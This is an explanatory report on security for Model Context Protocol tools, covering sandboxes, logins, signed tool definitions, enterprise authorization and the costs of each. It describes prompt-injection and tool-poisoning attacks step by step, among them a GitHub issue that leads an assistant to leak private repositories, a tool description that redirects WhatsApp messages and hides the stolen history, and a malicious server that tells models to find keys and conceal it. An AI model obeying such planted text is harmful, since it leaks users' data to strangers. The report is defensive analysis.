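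Even a correct manifest may not restrict a server much. Of the 296 servers, 83.1% needed network access, 79.6% needed environment variables and 74.1% needed to read files. A typical manifest therefore includes all three permissions, which are enough to steal a key. Most of the protection comes from the next step, when the user chooses which folder, variables and site the server can access.

### What AgentBox blocked and missed

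The first security test used a server built to steal an SSH key. Run normally, the server read the key and sent it out. With network access blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key. The other tests used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Server that steals an SSH key | Blocked |
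| Map and weather servers that secretly change the address they contact | Both blocked |
| Time server whose description tells the model to redirect a cryptocurrency payment made through another server | Missed |
| Chat server open to SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command | Missed |
| Six challenge servers that misuse files, commands or the network | All blocked |
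| Challenge server that combines several attacks | Blocked in part |
| Two challenge servers that inject instructions into the model | Both missed |
| Challenge server that reveals access tokens in an error message | Left out as too artificial |

Bühler and colleagues count nine blocked attacks and conclude that AgentBox stopped every attack on the user's system. It fully stopped eight of the 14 public servers. The four it missed caused harm using access that the policy allowed, or without touching the user's files or network. In the payment attack, for example, the time server only supplied a description. The model then sent the payment server an ordinary transfer request with the wrong recipient.

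These results depend on having the right policy. The researchers wrote the manifests for the ten challenge servers themselves after examining the code, and one of them acted as the user and approved the permissions. A malicious server might request every permission in its manifest, and a hurried user might agree. The test is good evidence that a container enforces a sensible policy, but it provides little evidence about whether people will end up with one.

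AgentBox slows a server mainly at start-up. Over five runs, it added 89 to 321 ms to a server's start-up time on a Mac and 181 to 433 ms on Linux, excluding the time to download and install packages. Once the server was running, reading or writing a file, reading an environment variable or fetching a web page took on average 0.6 ms longer on the Mac and 0.29 ms longer on Linux. Most servers start once per session, so few users would notice the start-up delay.

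### Can a sandbox block the attack and keep the tool working?

A sandbox that blocks everything is secure but useless. Huang and colleagues tested both sides with MCP-FSD, a system that looks for tools able to read files beyond their purpose. It gathered listings for 21,097 MCP servers and analysed the code of 4,292. For each promising candidate, a language model drafted a policy with the least access the tool seemed to need. The system then planted a fake credential outside the allowed folders and ran three tests:

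1. It sent the tool a hostile request without a sandbox, to see whether the fake credential leaked.
2. It sent a legitimate request inside the sandbox, to see whether the tool still worked.
3. It repeated the hostile request inside the sandbox, to see whether the leak had stopped.

The researchers confirmed 150 cases that passed all three tests. In 136, the exact text of the fake credential appeared in the unconfined tool's reply but not in the confined tool's. For the other 14, the researchers relied on different evidence, such as changes to files. The attacks needed little skill, since a plain file path was enough in 144 cases. Only six required hiding the path inside a specially made document, such as a Word file. All the tests used nono, a sandbox based on macOS's Seatbelt.

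A case counted as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped the attack and let the legitimate request through. Any case where it failed at either would have been excluded, so this result is not a 100% success rate for sandboxing. It does show that a narrow policy can work for many real tools without changes to their code. But each tool had to complete only one legitimate task, and Huang and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the policies, so the result doesn't show how often an automatically written policy would break a tool.

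Wang and Zheng ran a smaller test of Sandlock, with ten checks that included reading a file outside the allowed folders, connecting to an unlisted address and exceeding a memory limit. Sandlock allowed or blocked each action as its policy required. These checks confirm that the sandbox works as designed, but none involved an attacker looking for a way around it. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock.

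The evidence is strongest for simple attacks, in which a tool opens a file or contacts an address that its task doesn't require. In all three evaluations, the sandbox stopped the simple attacks that the researchers tried. Only the AgentBox and Sandlock teams measured speed, and both found little slowdown once a program was running. The harder problem is choosing the policy. Huang and colleagues suggest that when a server sends the client its list of tools, it should include the files each tool needs, so that the host could show them to the user and enforce those limits. MCP currently has no field for this, and a malicious server could ask for too much, but the user would at least see the request before the tool ran.

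### Why a local sandbox can't confine a remote server

The developer's sandbox works because her own operating system runs the converter and handles each of its requests to open a file or use the network. The issue tracker's server runs on the tracker company's machines, so no rule on her laptop can stop it from reading a customer's record or sending data to another company.

A sandbox around her assistant can still control whether it connects to the tracker and which local files it could send there. If the network rules leave out an unfamiliar server, the assistant can't contact it. But once the assistant has sent the text of a design document to a permitted server, only that server's operator can limit what happens to the text. The operator can sandbox the server, but the developer has no technical way to check that it has.

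## Which attacks pass both safeguards?

In the earlier example, the stranger used a bug report to request a private file from the developer's disk, and a sandbox around the converter stopped the theft. The stranger could instead target data in the issue tracker. Suppose the tracker holds her team's private projects as well as the public one, and her assistant's token covers both. The stranger writes a bug report telling AI assistants to look up recent issues in the private projects and post a summary as a comment. When the developer asks about new bugs, the model reads the report, fetches the private issues and posts the summary where anyone can see it.

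The tracker accepts these requests because they carry the developer's own valid token. A sandbox around the tracker's server doesn't stop them, because the server needs access to the data and is handling it as designed. The assistant's own sandbox has to allow connections to the tracker, or the tool would be useless. The requests are wrong only because they originated in a stranger's text, and neither safeguard checks for that.

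Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an outsider's instructions and a way to send data out. A single issue tracker can supply all three. In *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, Willison (2025) describes such an attack on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes workplace software. An outsider files a support ticket containing instructions, an employee runs an AI action on it, and the model follows the instructions with the employee's privileges. The stolen data can end up in the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) describes a similar demonstration on the database service Supabase, where text in a support ticket could lead a coding assistant to expose private tables.

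### GitHub: private data in a public pull request

The test in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used a demonstration GitHub account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository. The researchers filed one complaining that the game's author deserved more recognition, with instructions to read the author's other repositories and write about the author. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

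The model read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

Authentication worked as designed, since the user had connected the account and GitHub received valid requests. A sandbox around the server would have had to allow connections to GitHub, and the attack used no other site and no local files. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

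The NSA points out that users of this server gave it blanket access, which could cover all their public and private repositories. With a token for the Pacman repository alone, the model would have had nothing private to read. A read-only token for all repositories would have blocked the pull request, but the private text would still have entered the conversation, and another connected tool could have sent it out.

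Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for agents and recommends limiting each session to one repository. Its rule blocks any call that names a different repository from the one in earlier calls. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, but this one is simple enough for any host to apply.

GitHub later added a partial remedy. In August 2025, it announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). The scan would catch a leaked password but miss a salary or a plan to move abroad, because these don't look like credentials.

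### WhatsApp: a tool that never had to run

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that used one server's tool description to misuse another server's tool. The researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. The fact tool's description contained instructions to redirect any WhatsApp message to a different number and include the user's chat history. Because the host puts every server's descriptions into the same input, the model followed these instructions when it used the trusted server's tool. The model sent the researchers the chat history without ever calling the fact tool.

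The user had to approve the outgoing message, but the approval window showed only an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The chat history came after a long run of spaces, so the user could see it only by scrolling right.

The trusted server was already logged in to the user's account, so its requests passed authentication. A login for the second server would only have confirmed that the assistant had reached the attacker's server. Invariant Labs states that sandboxing is "not a relevant mitigation" here. This is correct for a sandbox around either server, because the malicious server only supplied text and the trusted one needed both the chats and the connection to WhatsApp.

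Letting the tool read chats but not send messages would have blocked this route, but it would also have made the tool half as useful. Limiting messages to the user's saved contacts would have blocked it too, unless the attacker was one of them. A looser rule that allowed replies to anyone who had written first would have failed in the researchers' second experiment, where they used no malicious server and only sent the target a WhatsApp message containing instructions. This attack was harder to get working, but it still leaked the user's contacts.

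Attackers could exploit a 2026 flaw in a WhatsApp MCP server without fooling the model. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46555*, versions before 0.2.1 had a local interface that required no login and would attach any file the user could read. Any other program running as that user, including another MCP server, could use it to send messages from the account or steal files. A login would have stopped those programs, and a sandbox would have kept the user's private keys out of reach.

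### How do AI applications handle poisoned tools?

The fact-of-the-day attack is an example of tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) tested four such attacks on seven AI applications in November 2025. The attacks were attempts to read sensitive files, log the user's activity, create a phishing link, and download and run a script.

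Of the 28 combinations of application and attack, the application prevented the attack in 16, partly limited it in seven and let it succeed in five. Four of the five successful attacks were against the code editor Cursor, and the other was against the coding assistant Cline. None of the seven applications was fully safe against all four attacks, and five did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content before passing them to the model.

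Huang and colleagues' test can't separate the effect of the application from that of the model, though they conclude that the application matters more. Most of the applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in three of them the file attack failed because that model refused to read the files. Cursor ran with its default selection of models, so a different model may explain some of its failures. The results are also a year old.

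Whether a sandbox can stop the file attack depends on what it encloses. The poisoned tool supposedly added two numbers, but its description included instructions for the model to read a private file first and pass the contents as an extra argument. A sandbox around the malicious server would not have helped, because the application read the file using its own access, but a sandbox around the whole agent could have hidden the file.

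### Asana: valid logins, mixed customers

Asana makes project-management software for many organisations and has to keep each one's data separate. It released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug could have let users see other organisations' data, according to UpGuard (2025). Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and notified customers on 16 June. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug affected roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers.

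UpGuard found no indication that attackers had exploited the bug or that users had viewed one another's data. But the bug could have exposed data without any instructions from an outsider, since a legitimate user making an ordinary request could have received the wrong organisation's tasks.

A login establishes who is asking, but the server still has to use that identity to limit each lookup. Narrower scopes would have helped only a little, because a permission to read tasks doesn't limit whose tasks can be read. A sandbox around a server that handles every tenant's data can't keep one tenant's data from another. The operator could do that by running a separate process for each tenant, with a credential that opens only that tenant's data.

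### Tools that change after approval

Invariant Labs gave its fact-of-the-day tool a harmless description at first. The server switched to a malicious one the second time it started, after the user had approved the tool. Security researchers call this a rug pull. It works because many applications ask for approval once and don't report later changes.

In August 2026 someone tried the same idea outside the laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server called productivity-suite that offered to format and summarise text. A quick inspection would have found nothing wrong, because the server waited until a client had made three tool calls before it began returning malicious descriptions. These directed the model to look for private keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. A single GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests in 74 minutes, most of them adding the server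 to other projects' settings. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open, and GitHub showed none as merged, so there is no sign that the campaign succeeded.

A client can catch this kind of change by saving a hash of each tool's description and schema when the user approves the tool. If a later copy doesn't match, the client asks for approval again. Fogel recommends this, and Willison wants applications to show users the descriptions and alert them to changes.

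A fingerprint detects changes to a tool's description, while pinning a package version keeps its code from changing. Pinning would not have helped against productivity-suite, because its malicious text was in the code from the start. The email package postmark-mcp, which began copying messages to an outsider, would have passed a fingerprint check because its code could change while its description stayed the same. With a remote server, the user has no copy of the code to pin, so the operator can change what a tool does at any time.

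### What does a signed tool definition prove?

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes signing tool definitions. The provider signs a tool's name, description, schema, version number and list of permissions with a private key. The client verifies the signature with the provider's public key before showing the tool to the user or the model. It then stores the approved version and a hash of the definition, and asks for approval again if either changes. A variant uses OAuth to confirm the provider's identity, and an optional policy check can refuse individual calls based on circumstances such as the time or the sensitivity of the data.

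A valid signature shows that the holder of the provider's key published this definition and that nobody has altered it since. This would stop an impostor from passing off a copy of a well-known tool's description as the original. The stored hash would also have flagged the change in the WhatsApp attack, but the user would still have had to read the new description and refuse it.

ETDI protects less against changes in a tool's behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts scanning the user's documents for financial information while still labelled version 1.0. Their design requires a new signed version whenever the tool's function changes, but a dishonest provider can ignore that rule and leave the definition unchanged, so the signature remains valid and the client detects no change. The definition can include a hash of the tool's programming interface, but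 the provider could add the scanning code without changing the interface. A sandbox without access to the documents folder would still stop the tool from scanning it.

The researchers published code to show that the design is feasible. They did not measure how many attacks it stops, how much delay it adds or how users respond to repeated approval requests.

### What does attested admission prove?

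*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) moves the decision to accept a server from the individual user to an organisation. A server publishes a signed statement of its identity and the level of sensitive data it may handle. The host accepts the server only if the signature comes from a key that the organisation already trusts and that has authority to approve the stated level. The organisation also lists the tools the assistant may use on each server. In Metere's example, an assistant may search Gmail and create drafts, but if it asks to delete everything, the host refuses the request before it reaches the network.

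Metere's company, Enclawed, ships the system, and all 48 of its tests passed. In a larger trial, the host rejected all 27,025 different tool names that a language model generated to bypass the list, and all 14,378 statements that it forged.

Those totals overstate how thoroughly the safeguards were tested. The host accepts a tool name only if it exactly matches one on the list, so thousands of misspelled names all test the same rule. The forgeries were bound to fail because the model didn't have a trusted key. The hand-written tests were more informative because they revealed that an earlier version accepted a valid statement presented by the wrong server.

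None of these tests covers an attacker who uses a permitted tool. The GitHub attack needed only to read issues, read files and open a pull request, and an organisation might well allow all three. Metere acknowledges that the system doesn't stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, and leaves separate monitoring to catch later changes to those tools. The system's strict mode would probably have kept out the fact-of-the-day server, because nobody with a trusted key would have vouched for it, but the other mode only warns.

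The main example also shows that the scheme is far from general use. Google publishes no such statement for its Gmail server, so the host relies on Enclawed's own signed connector. The live Gmail test therefore checked the list of tools but had no statement from Google to check.

### Why a signature doesn't make a tool honest

With both proposals, the client learns who vouches for a tool and has to trust that party's judgement and security. A malicious developer can sign a malicious tool with a valid key, and an honest developer can lose control of the signing process. OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) describes attackers who took over software build systems and used them to produce malicious packages with valid signatures.

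Remote attestation can provide stronger evidence. Special hardware measures the program a server is running, and the client checks that measurement before connecting. This could give the developer some of the evidence she lacks about the tracker's server. But the Coalition for Secure AI cautions that attestation doesn't protect against vulnerabilities in the approved code, so a server with Asana's bug could pass the check.

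A legitimate, correctly signed tool can still return text written by a stranger. GitHub's server was genuine, and it was designed to return the issue exactly as the attacker had written it.

### The running example, attack by attack

The table shows the developer's two servers with both safeguards applied. It assumes the tracker checks every token properly and the converter runs under the narrow policy described earlier, with no network access.

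| Attack | Stopped by authentication? | Limited by sandboxing? | What neither stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger calls the tracker's server | Yes, the stranger has no valid token | Only as a second barrier on the operator's machines | Use of a stolen token that is still valid |
| Someone presents a token issued for another service | Yes, the audience is wrong | No | Nothing further, as long as the tracker checks the audience |
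| The converter is a malicious package | No, the developer chose to run it | Yes, it can reach only the permitted folders | Damage to the documents it may change |
| An issue contains injected text | No, the request carries the developer's own token | Partly: the converter can't open files outside its folder | Copying private issues into a public comment |
| A tool changes after approval | No, the server's identity is the same | For the converter, yes: the old limits still apply | A new description that steers the model towards other tools |

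The sandbox helps against a changed tool only if the update can't also loosen the sandbox's policy. Otherwise, an update could give the converter network access. Any request for more access should therefore need new approval, even when the tool's description is unchanged.

### Do the safeguards give false assurance?

Some critics argue that built-in safeguards could make people less careful, though the demonstrations don't show that they do. A user who sees that a tool has a login and a sandbox may choose "Always Allow", and a manager may decide that the assistant is ready for confidential data. The GitHub case gives this argument some support, because the server came from GitHub and had a working login. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that poorly designed tools can undermine even robust authentication. But people who choose "Always Allow" may instead be tired of approving calls, and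 they would be in more danger without a sandbox.

The reply is that the safeguards limit the damage from an injection they can't prevent. This holds for data that the tool doesn't need. The converter's sandbox keeps the developer's private key out of reach even if the stranger has fooled the model, and a token limited to one repository would have protected every private repository in the GitHub test. The reply is much weaker when the stolen data is what the tool exists to handle. A WhatsApp assistant has to read chats and send messages, which is all the access the attacker needed.

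Separating the tasks is safer in those cases. The developer could review public bug reports in a session whose token covers only the public project, and handle private projects in another session that never loads text from strangers. The first session would have no private data to leak, and outsiders could not insert instructions into the second unless someone had copied a stranger's text into a private issue.

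The critics are right about checklists that cover only whether a login and a sandbox exist. A setup could pass with a token for the developer's whole account and a sandbox that lets the converter read her entire home folder. An injected instruction could then do nearly as much harm as with no safeguards. A more useful check would list what each session can read, who can put text into it, and where it can send data.

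## What do the safeguards cost developers and users?

Login checks and sandboxes add little delay, so their main burden is the time people spend registering clients, logging in, writing policies and working out why a tool has stopped working.

### A thousand registrations

Registering a client with an authorization server in advance is easy for one assistant and one issue tracker. But 20 clients and 50 separately run servers need up to 1,000 registrations, and each additional server can require 20 more. MCP had removed the need to write a separate connector for each pair of client and server, but adding logins can require a separate registration for each pair.

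According to the Model Context Protocol's proposal for client ID metadata documents, either the client's maker or its user has to register the client by hand. The assistant's maker doesn't know which servers people will add. The developer using the assistant does know, but she would have to find the tracker's settings for outside applications, create an entry and copy the ID into her assistant. Slides from the IETF give the example of an open-source chat app connecting to a privately hosted chat server. The app's author and the server's owner may never have heard of each other.

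Some client developers registered with a few large authorization servers and used dynamic registration for the rest, which saved them work but created more for the operators of those servers. According to Model Context Protocol, a person who uses Claude Desktop on Windows and then on a Mac creates two registrations, and an administrator may find hundreds or thousands of registrations for one application. Anyone on the internet can create them, so operators also have to guard against floods of registrations.

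As of May 2026, Microsoft's Entra, a login service for organisations, did not support dynamic registration, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. Administrators had to register each client themselves. Entra also did not list PKCE support in its metadata, so strict clients such as Claude Code and VS Code stopped the login. MCP has a good reason for requiring clients to check for PKCE support, but server developers who had chosen a mainstream login provider had to publish corrected metadata before these clients could connect.

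A static key avoids all of this. That probably helps explain why about half the server projects in Astrix's survey used keys or personal access tokens, though the survey did not ask developers why. Bil Harmer, head of security at the database company Supabase, describes the same shortcut in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. Before June 2026, people who wanted to use Supabase through Claude had to own the organisation's account or get a personal access token from someone who did.

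Client ID metadata documents replace the 1,000 registrations with 20 files, one for each client. A company with a website can easily publish its file, but the author of a small desktop program may have to set up hosting for it. The files can't stop a malicious local program from posing as the real client, so MCP's maintainers have proposed that each client's maker also build and maintain a service that signs short-lived statements of the client's identity.

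### Logins, expired tokens and agents working alone

Users have to log in to each service separately. The developer logs in to the tracker, then the calendar, then the design tool, and reads a consent page each time. Tokens expire at different times because each authorization server sets its own policy. When a token expires, the browser takes the user through another login, as hi120ki explained in *MCP Authentication and Authorization* (July 2025).

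That is a small nuisance for someone at her desk. But if she leaves the assistant sorting bug reports overnight and the login expires, the work stops until she comes back. The same happens if the assistant finds halfway through that it needs permission to write as well as read. A valid refresh token can renew the login without her, but only she can approve wider access.

Some agents run without a user, such as one that checks a company's servers every night. MCP's OAuth Client Credentials extension lets these agents log in under their own identity. The operator then has to decide what the agent may do, since there is no user whose permissions it could act with. According to Model Context Protocol, clients must add support for this extension, and it is never active by default.

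### One approval for a whole company

In June 2026 the maintainers declared another extension stable. The announcement, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), described repeated consent prompts as one of the biggest pain points for organisations. The extension moves the decision from each employee to the employer's identity provider, the service that runs the company's single login. The technical guide, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, sets out the process. For the developer and her tracker, it works as follows:

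1. Her company's administrator adds the tracker to the identity provider's list of approved servers and chooses which groups of staff may use it.
2. She logs in to her assistant with her company account. The identity provider gives the client a signed record of who she is, which the client keeps.
3. When the client needs the tracker, it sends this record to the identity provider and asks for an identity assertion, a signed statement addressed to the tracker's authorization server.
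4. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If she may not use the tracker, the client gets an error and never receives a token.
5. If she may, the client sends the assertion to the tracker's authorization server, which checks it and returns an access token.
6. The client calls the tracker with this token, exactly as it would after an ordinary login.

An employee logs in once and never sees a connected tool's consent page. New staff at the payments company Ramp used to go through separate approvals. Cameron Leavenworth, an engineer there, reports in Anthropic's launch post that 2,000 employees now get their connections through Okta, an identity provider, with no extra steps. If each of them used ten servers, that would avoid 20,000 individual approvals.

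Employers also save effort when someone leaves, because they can withdraw access in one place. Anthropic tells server developers that tokens they have already issued stay valid until they expire, so the guide slightly overstates how fast this works when it says "immediately". With one-hour tokens, a dismissed employee could keep access for up to an hour. The client can renew short-lived tokens without interrupting users, so companies have less reason to issue long-lived ones.

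Much of the remaining work falls on the people who run the servers. Anthropic's instructions list nine checks that an authorization server must make on every assertion. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026) points out that many servers had users choose an account or workspace on the consent page, and must now determine it from the assertion. If a server matches people to accounts incorrectly, an employee may end up with two accounts. Server developers will also have to maintain the ordinary login alongside the new one for some time. WorkOS sells software that does this work, but the need to maintain both logins follows from the design.

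The scheme leaves out most of MCP's users and servers. It doesn't help individuals without an employer's identity provider, and in Claude it is available only on the Team and Enterprise plans. In November 2026, Anthropic's help page listed Okta as the only supported identity provider and ten connectors, from a directory of more than 950. A newer option, still in beta, lets Claude issue the assertions itself for organisations without a supported identity provider. The scheme also doesn't help servers with no login, which don't require a token from the client, or servers that can register clients only dynamically. Users and servers that the scheme doesn't cover need a fallback, as Hosseini told InfoQ (2026). For now, that is the ordinary login.

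Aptible, which sells a gateway for MCP, objects in *MCP's new enterprise auth solves the easy problem* (2026) that access is all-or-nothing for each server, so an analyst allowed to query a database may also be able to delete its tables. This is less true than it was in June, because administrators can now limit the permissions Claude requests for each role. Aptible's other objection still holds. The identity provider records that the developer's assistant connected to the tracker, but not which tools it called or whether she or an agent acting alone initiated the calls.

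### When a sandbox breaks the tool

Suppose the converter needs the fonts installed on the developer's laptop, but whoever wrote its sandbox policy forgot to include the font folder. The kernel blocks access to the fonts, and the converter stops with an error or produces a PDF in the wrong typeface. The error may not mention the sandbox, so the developer may reasonably conclude that the converter is faulty.

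Engineers at the company behind the code editor Cursor met many problems like this when they sandboxed its agent's terminal commands. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report that many commands need unexpected privileges, even for basic steps in building or testing software. The agent also kept rerunning blocked commands without asking for more access. After the engineers changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible, the agent recovered much more often. An MCP host could also name the restriction when the converter fails, since the host applies the policy.

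In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum reported that its sandbox would not start on Linux machines with a particular security setting, or with the zsh command shell on macOS 26. Others said that it couldn't look up internet addresses, that search commands misbehaved, or that the network permissions they had set seemed to have no effect. The thread about internet addresses had 11 replies. Forum threads are good evidence of what can break, but they don't reliably show how often it does, because people whose sandbox works have little reason to post.

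The case closest to MCP is Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a first version that ran local MCP servers inside a virtual machine. Updates to the virtual machine broke the software those servers depended on. Servers that had to connect to another program on the computer, such as a database, could not run inside it. Anthropic also found the confined servers harder to audit, and moved them out of the virtual machine. They now run like any other program the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

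So a company that had already built the sandbox, and had security engineers to maintain it, gave up on confining local MCP servers in that product. This is a serious warning against confining every server by default. It is weaker evidence against lighter sandboxes, because a policy enforced by the operating system could let a server reach one database while blocking access to everything else.

The remaining isolation also prevented security software from monitoring activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so companies had to rely on logs that administrators collect afterwards. Security teams can find it hard to approve a safeguard that hides an agent from the company's monitoring.

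### Three operating systems

Developers who want a sandbox to work for all users have to build it several times for different operating systems. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, the editor's sandbox works on a Mac without any setup. On Linux it needs kernel version 6.2 or later, and on Windows users must first install WSL2, Microsoft's way of running Linux inside Windows. The Mac version uses Seatbelt, which has been deprecated since 2016, although Chrome and other major programs still use it.

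Windows has been the hardest platform to sandbox. In September 2025, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had no Windows sandbox, so users had to either approve nearly every command or let the agent do anything. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why none of Microsoft's tools were suitable. AppContainer suits programs whose exact needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's aren't. Windows Sandbox opens a temporary desktop separate from the user's own files and tools, and it isn't available in the Home edition of Windows. A third mechanism would have let every low-trust program on the machine write to the developer's project folder.

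Wiesen's first design needed no administrator rights, but it blocked the network only by giving programs false settings, which a hostile program could ignore. The final design creates two extra user accounts and a firewall rule, and needs an administrator's approval during setup. OpenAI still offers the first design as a fallback for people who can't get the final one to work. The code editor Zed has a similar gap. Its documentation warns that its Windows sandbox may not stop every escape attempt.

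A file converter is easier to sandbox than a coding agent because its author knows which files and network addresses it needs. AppContainer might therefore suit some MCP servers even though it didn't suit Codex.

### Who writes the rules?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. OpenAI's settings for its own staff, for example, add known development folders to the sandbox, allow expected network destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for the rest. A large company can spread that effort over thousands of employees, but the developer with one converter has to do it for herself.

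One way to reduce the work is to write fewer rules. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose a general boundary around the project instead of detailed lists of permitted commands. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who face too many approval requests to add narrow permissions for their common, safe tasks instead of repeatedly approving the same requests.

Even a short list of approved addresses can allow more than its author realizes. Cowork's sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service for the product to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could carry both hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic's engineers had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, but each entry allowed everything a program could do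 there. They added a proxy that rejects any key except the session's own.

Allowing everything takes much less effort. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let any command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything, that rule removes nearly all of the sandbox's protection. One user had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

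Claude Code's users take similar shortcuts with its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Most had written very broad rules, such as allowing any Python program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off altogether.

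### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Without a sandbox, the usual protection is to ask the user before each risky action. Anthropic put Claude Code users' approval rate for these requests at 93% in its earlier account of auto mode and at 97% in August 2026. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do object when a request seems worth reading.

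Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study and did not know which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

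People may take less care with a stranger's test project than with their own code, so users could catch more dangerous commands in real work. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic was promoting an automatic reviewer to replace the prompts, and that reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if careful users caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would miss more than half.

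Sandboxes reduce the number of prompts, because a program that can't leave its boundary needs less supervision. The often-repeated figure of 84% fewer prompts first appeared in October 2025, in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. Other makers of coding agents published figures in 2026:

| Product | What the maker compared | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic, October 2025) | Permission prompts with and without a sandbox for shell commands | 84% fewer prompts | Anthropic's internal use |
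| Cursor (Betts and colleagues, February 2026) | How often sandboxed and unsandboxed agents stopped | 40% fewer stops | Not specified |
| Codex (Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026) | Requests to leave the sandbox, reviewed by the user or by a second AI agent | 3 stops instead of 720 in 10,000 actions | Illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use |

These three results measure different things. Anthropic counted prompts and Cursor counted stops, and neither said how many sessions it compared or whether the tasks were similar. In the Codex snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, but many might not have needed approval anyway. The second agent's reviews, not the sandbox, reduced the stops from 720 to three.

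We can also infer little about MCP from the 84% figure, because the sandbox behind it doesn't cover local MCP servers. Even if the developer sandboxed her converter, her assistant might still ask for permission before every conversion, unless the assistant's maker let sandboxed tools run without asking.

Automatic reviewers reduce the interruptions further, but they don't replace a sandbox. In an early test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, Anthropic's reviewer let 17% through. A reviewer also judges an action partly by what the user asked for, so it can fail if an attacker has fooled the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that, among routine steps, asked Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network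 access would have stopped this, because the request came from the user.

### Does inconvenience explain the slow adoption?

About 40% of live MCP servers in the largest test had no login. Cursor's makers reported in February 2026 that only a third of requests on computers that supported its sandbox ran inside it. Inconvenience is the obvious explanation for both, and the evidence for it is fairly good in the case of sandboxing. Cowork's local servers broke inside a virtual machine, and many users have allowed whole categories of commands so that they wouldn't be prompted.

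The case for authentication depends more on assertion. When the maintainers announced enterprise-managed authorization, they claimed that the "authorization tax" on each user keeps most tools switched off, but they gave no figures. If they are right, employees should connect to more servers once their employer adopts the scheme. Anthropic, Okta and the companies using it could measure this, but the launch material contains only testimonials.

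A fast-changing specification is another possible cause. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* describes the July revision as the largest since June 2025 and the first with breaking changes. A developer who built dynamic registration in 2025 saw MCP adopt a preferred alternative that November and deprecate dynamic registration eight months later. Developers could reasonably wait for the rules to settle. But the changes explain outdated logins better than missing ones, since a developer could have required a simple key throughout. They explain even less about sandboxing, which a host can add without changing the protocol.

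Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, so many developers may have left their servers open without considering whether a login was worth the effort. Counting these servers makes adoption of authentication look slower than it is among servers in real use.

The remaining explanation is that the person who would do the work often isn't the one who would be harmed. The converter's author knows which folders it needs and could write its policy in a few lines, but gains little from this because the developer using the converter suffers the loss if it leaks a private key. The tracker's operator has more at stake, because customers may leave after a breach. This would explain why the ten connectors with enterprise-managed authorization all come from companies that sell to businesses. But those companies also have engineers to do the work, so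 the pattern also fits the view that inconvenience is the main obstacle.

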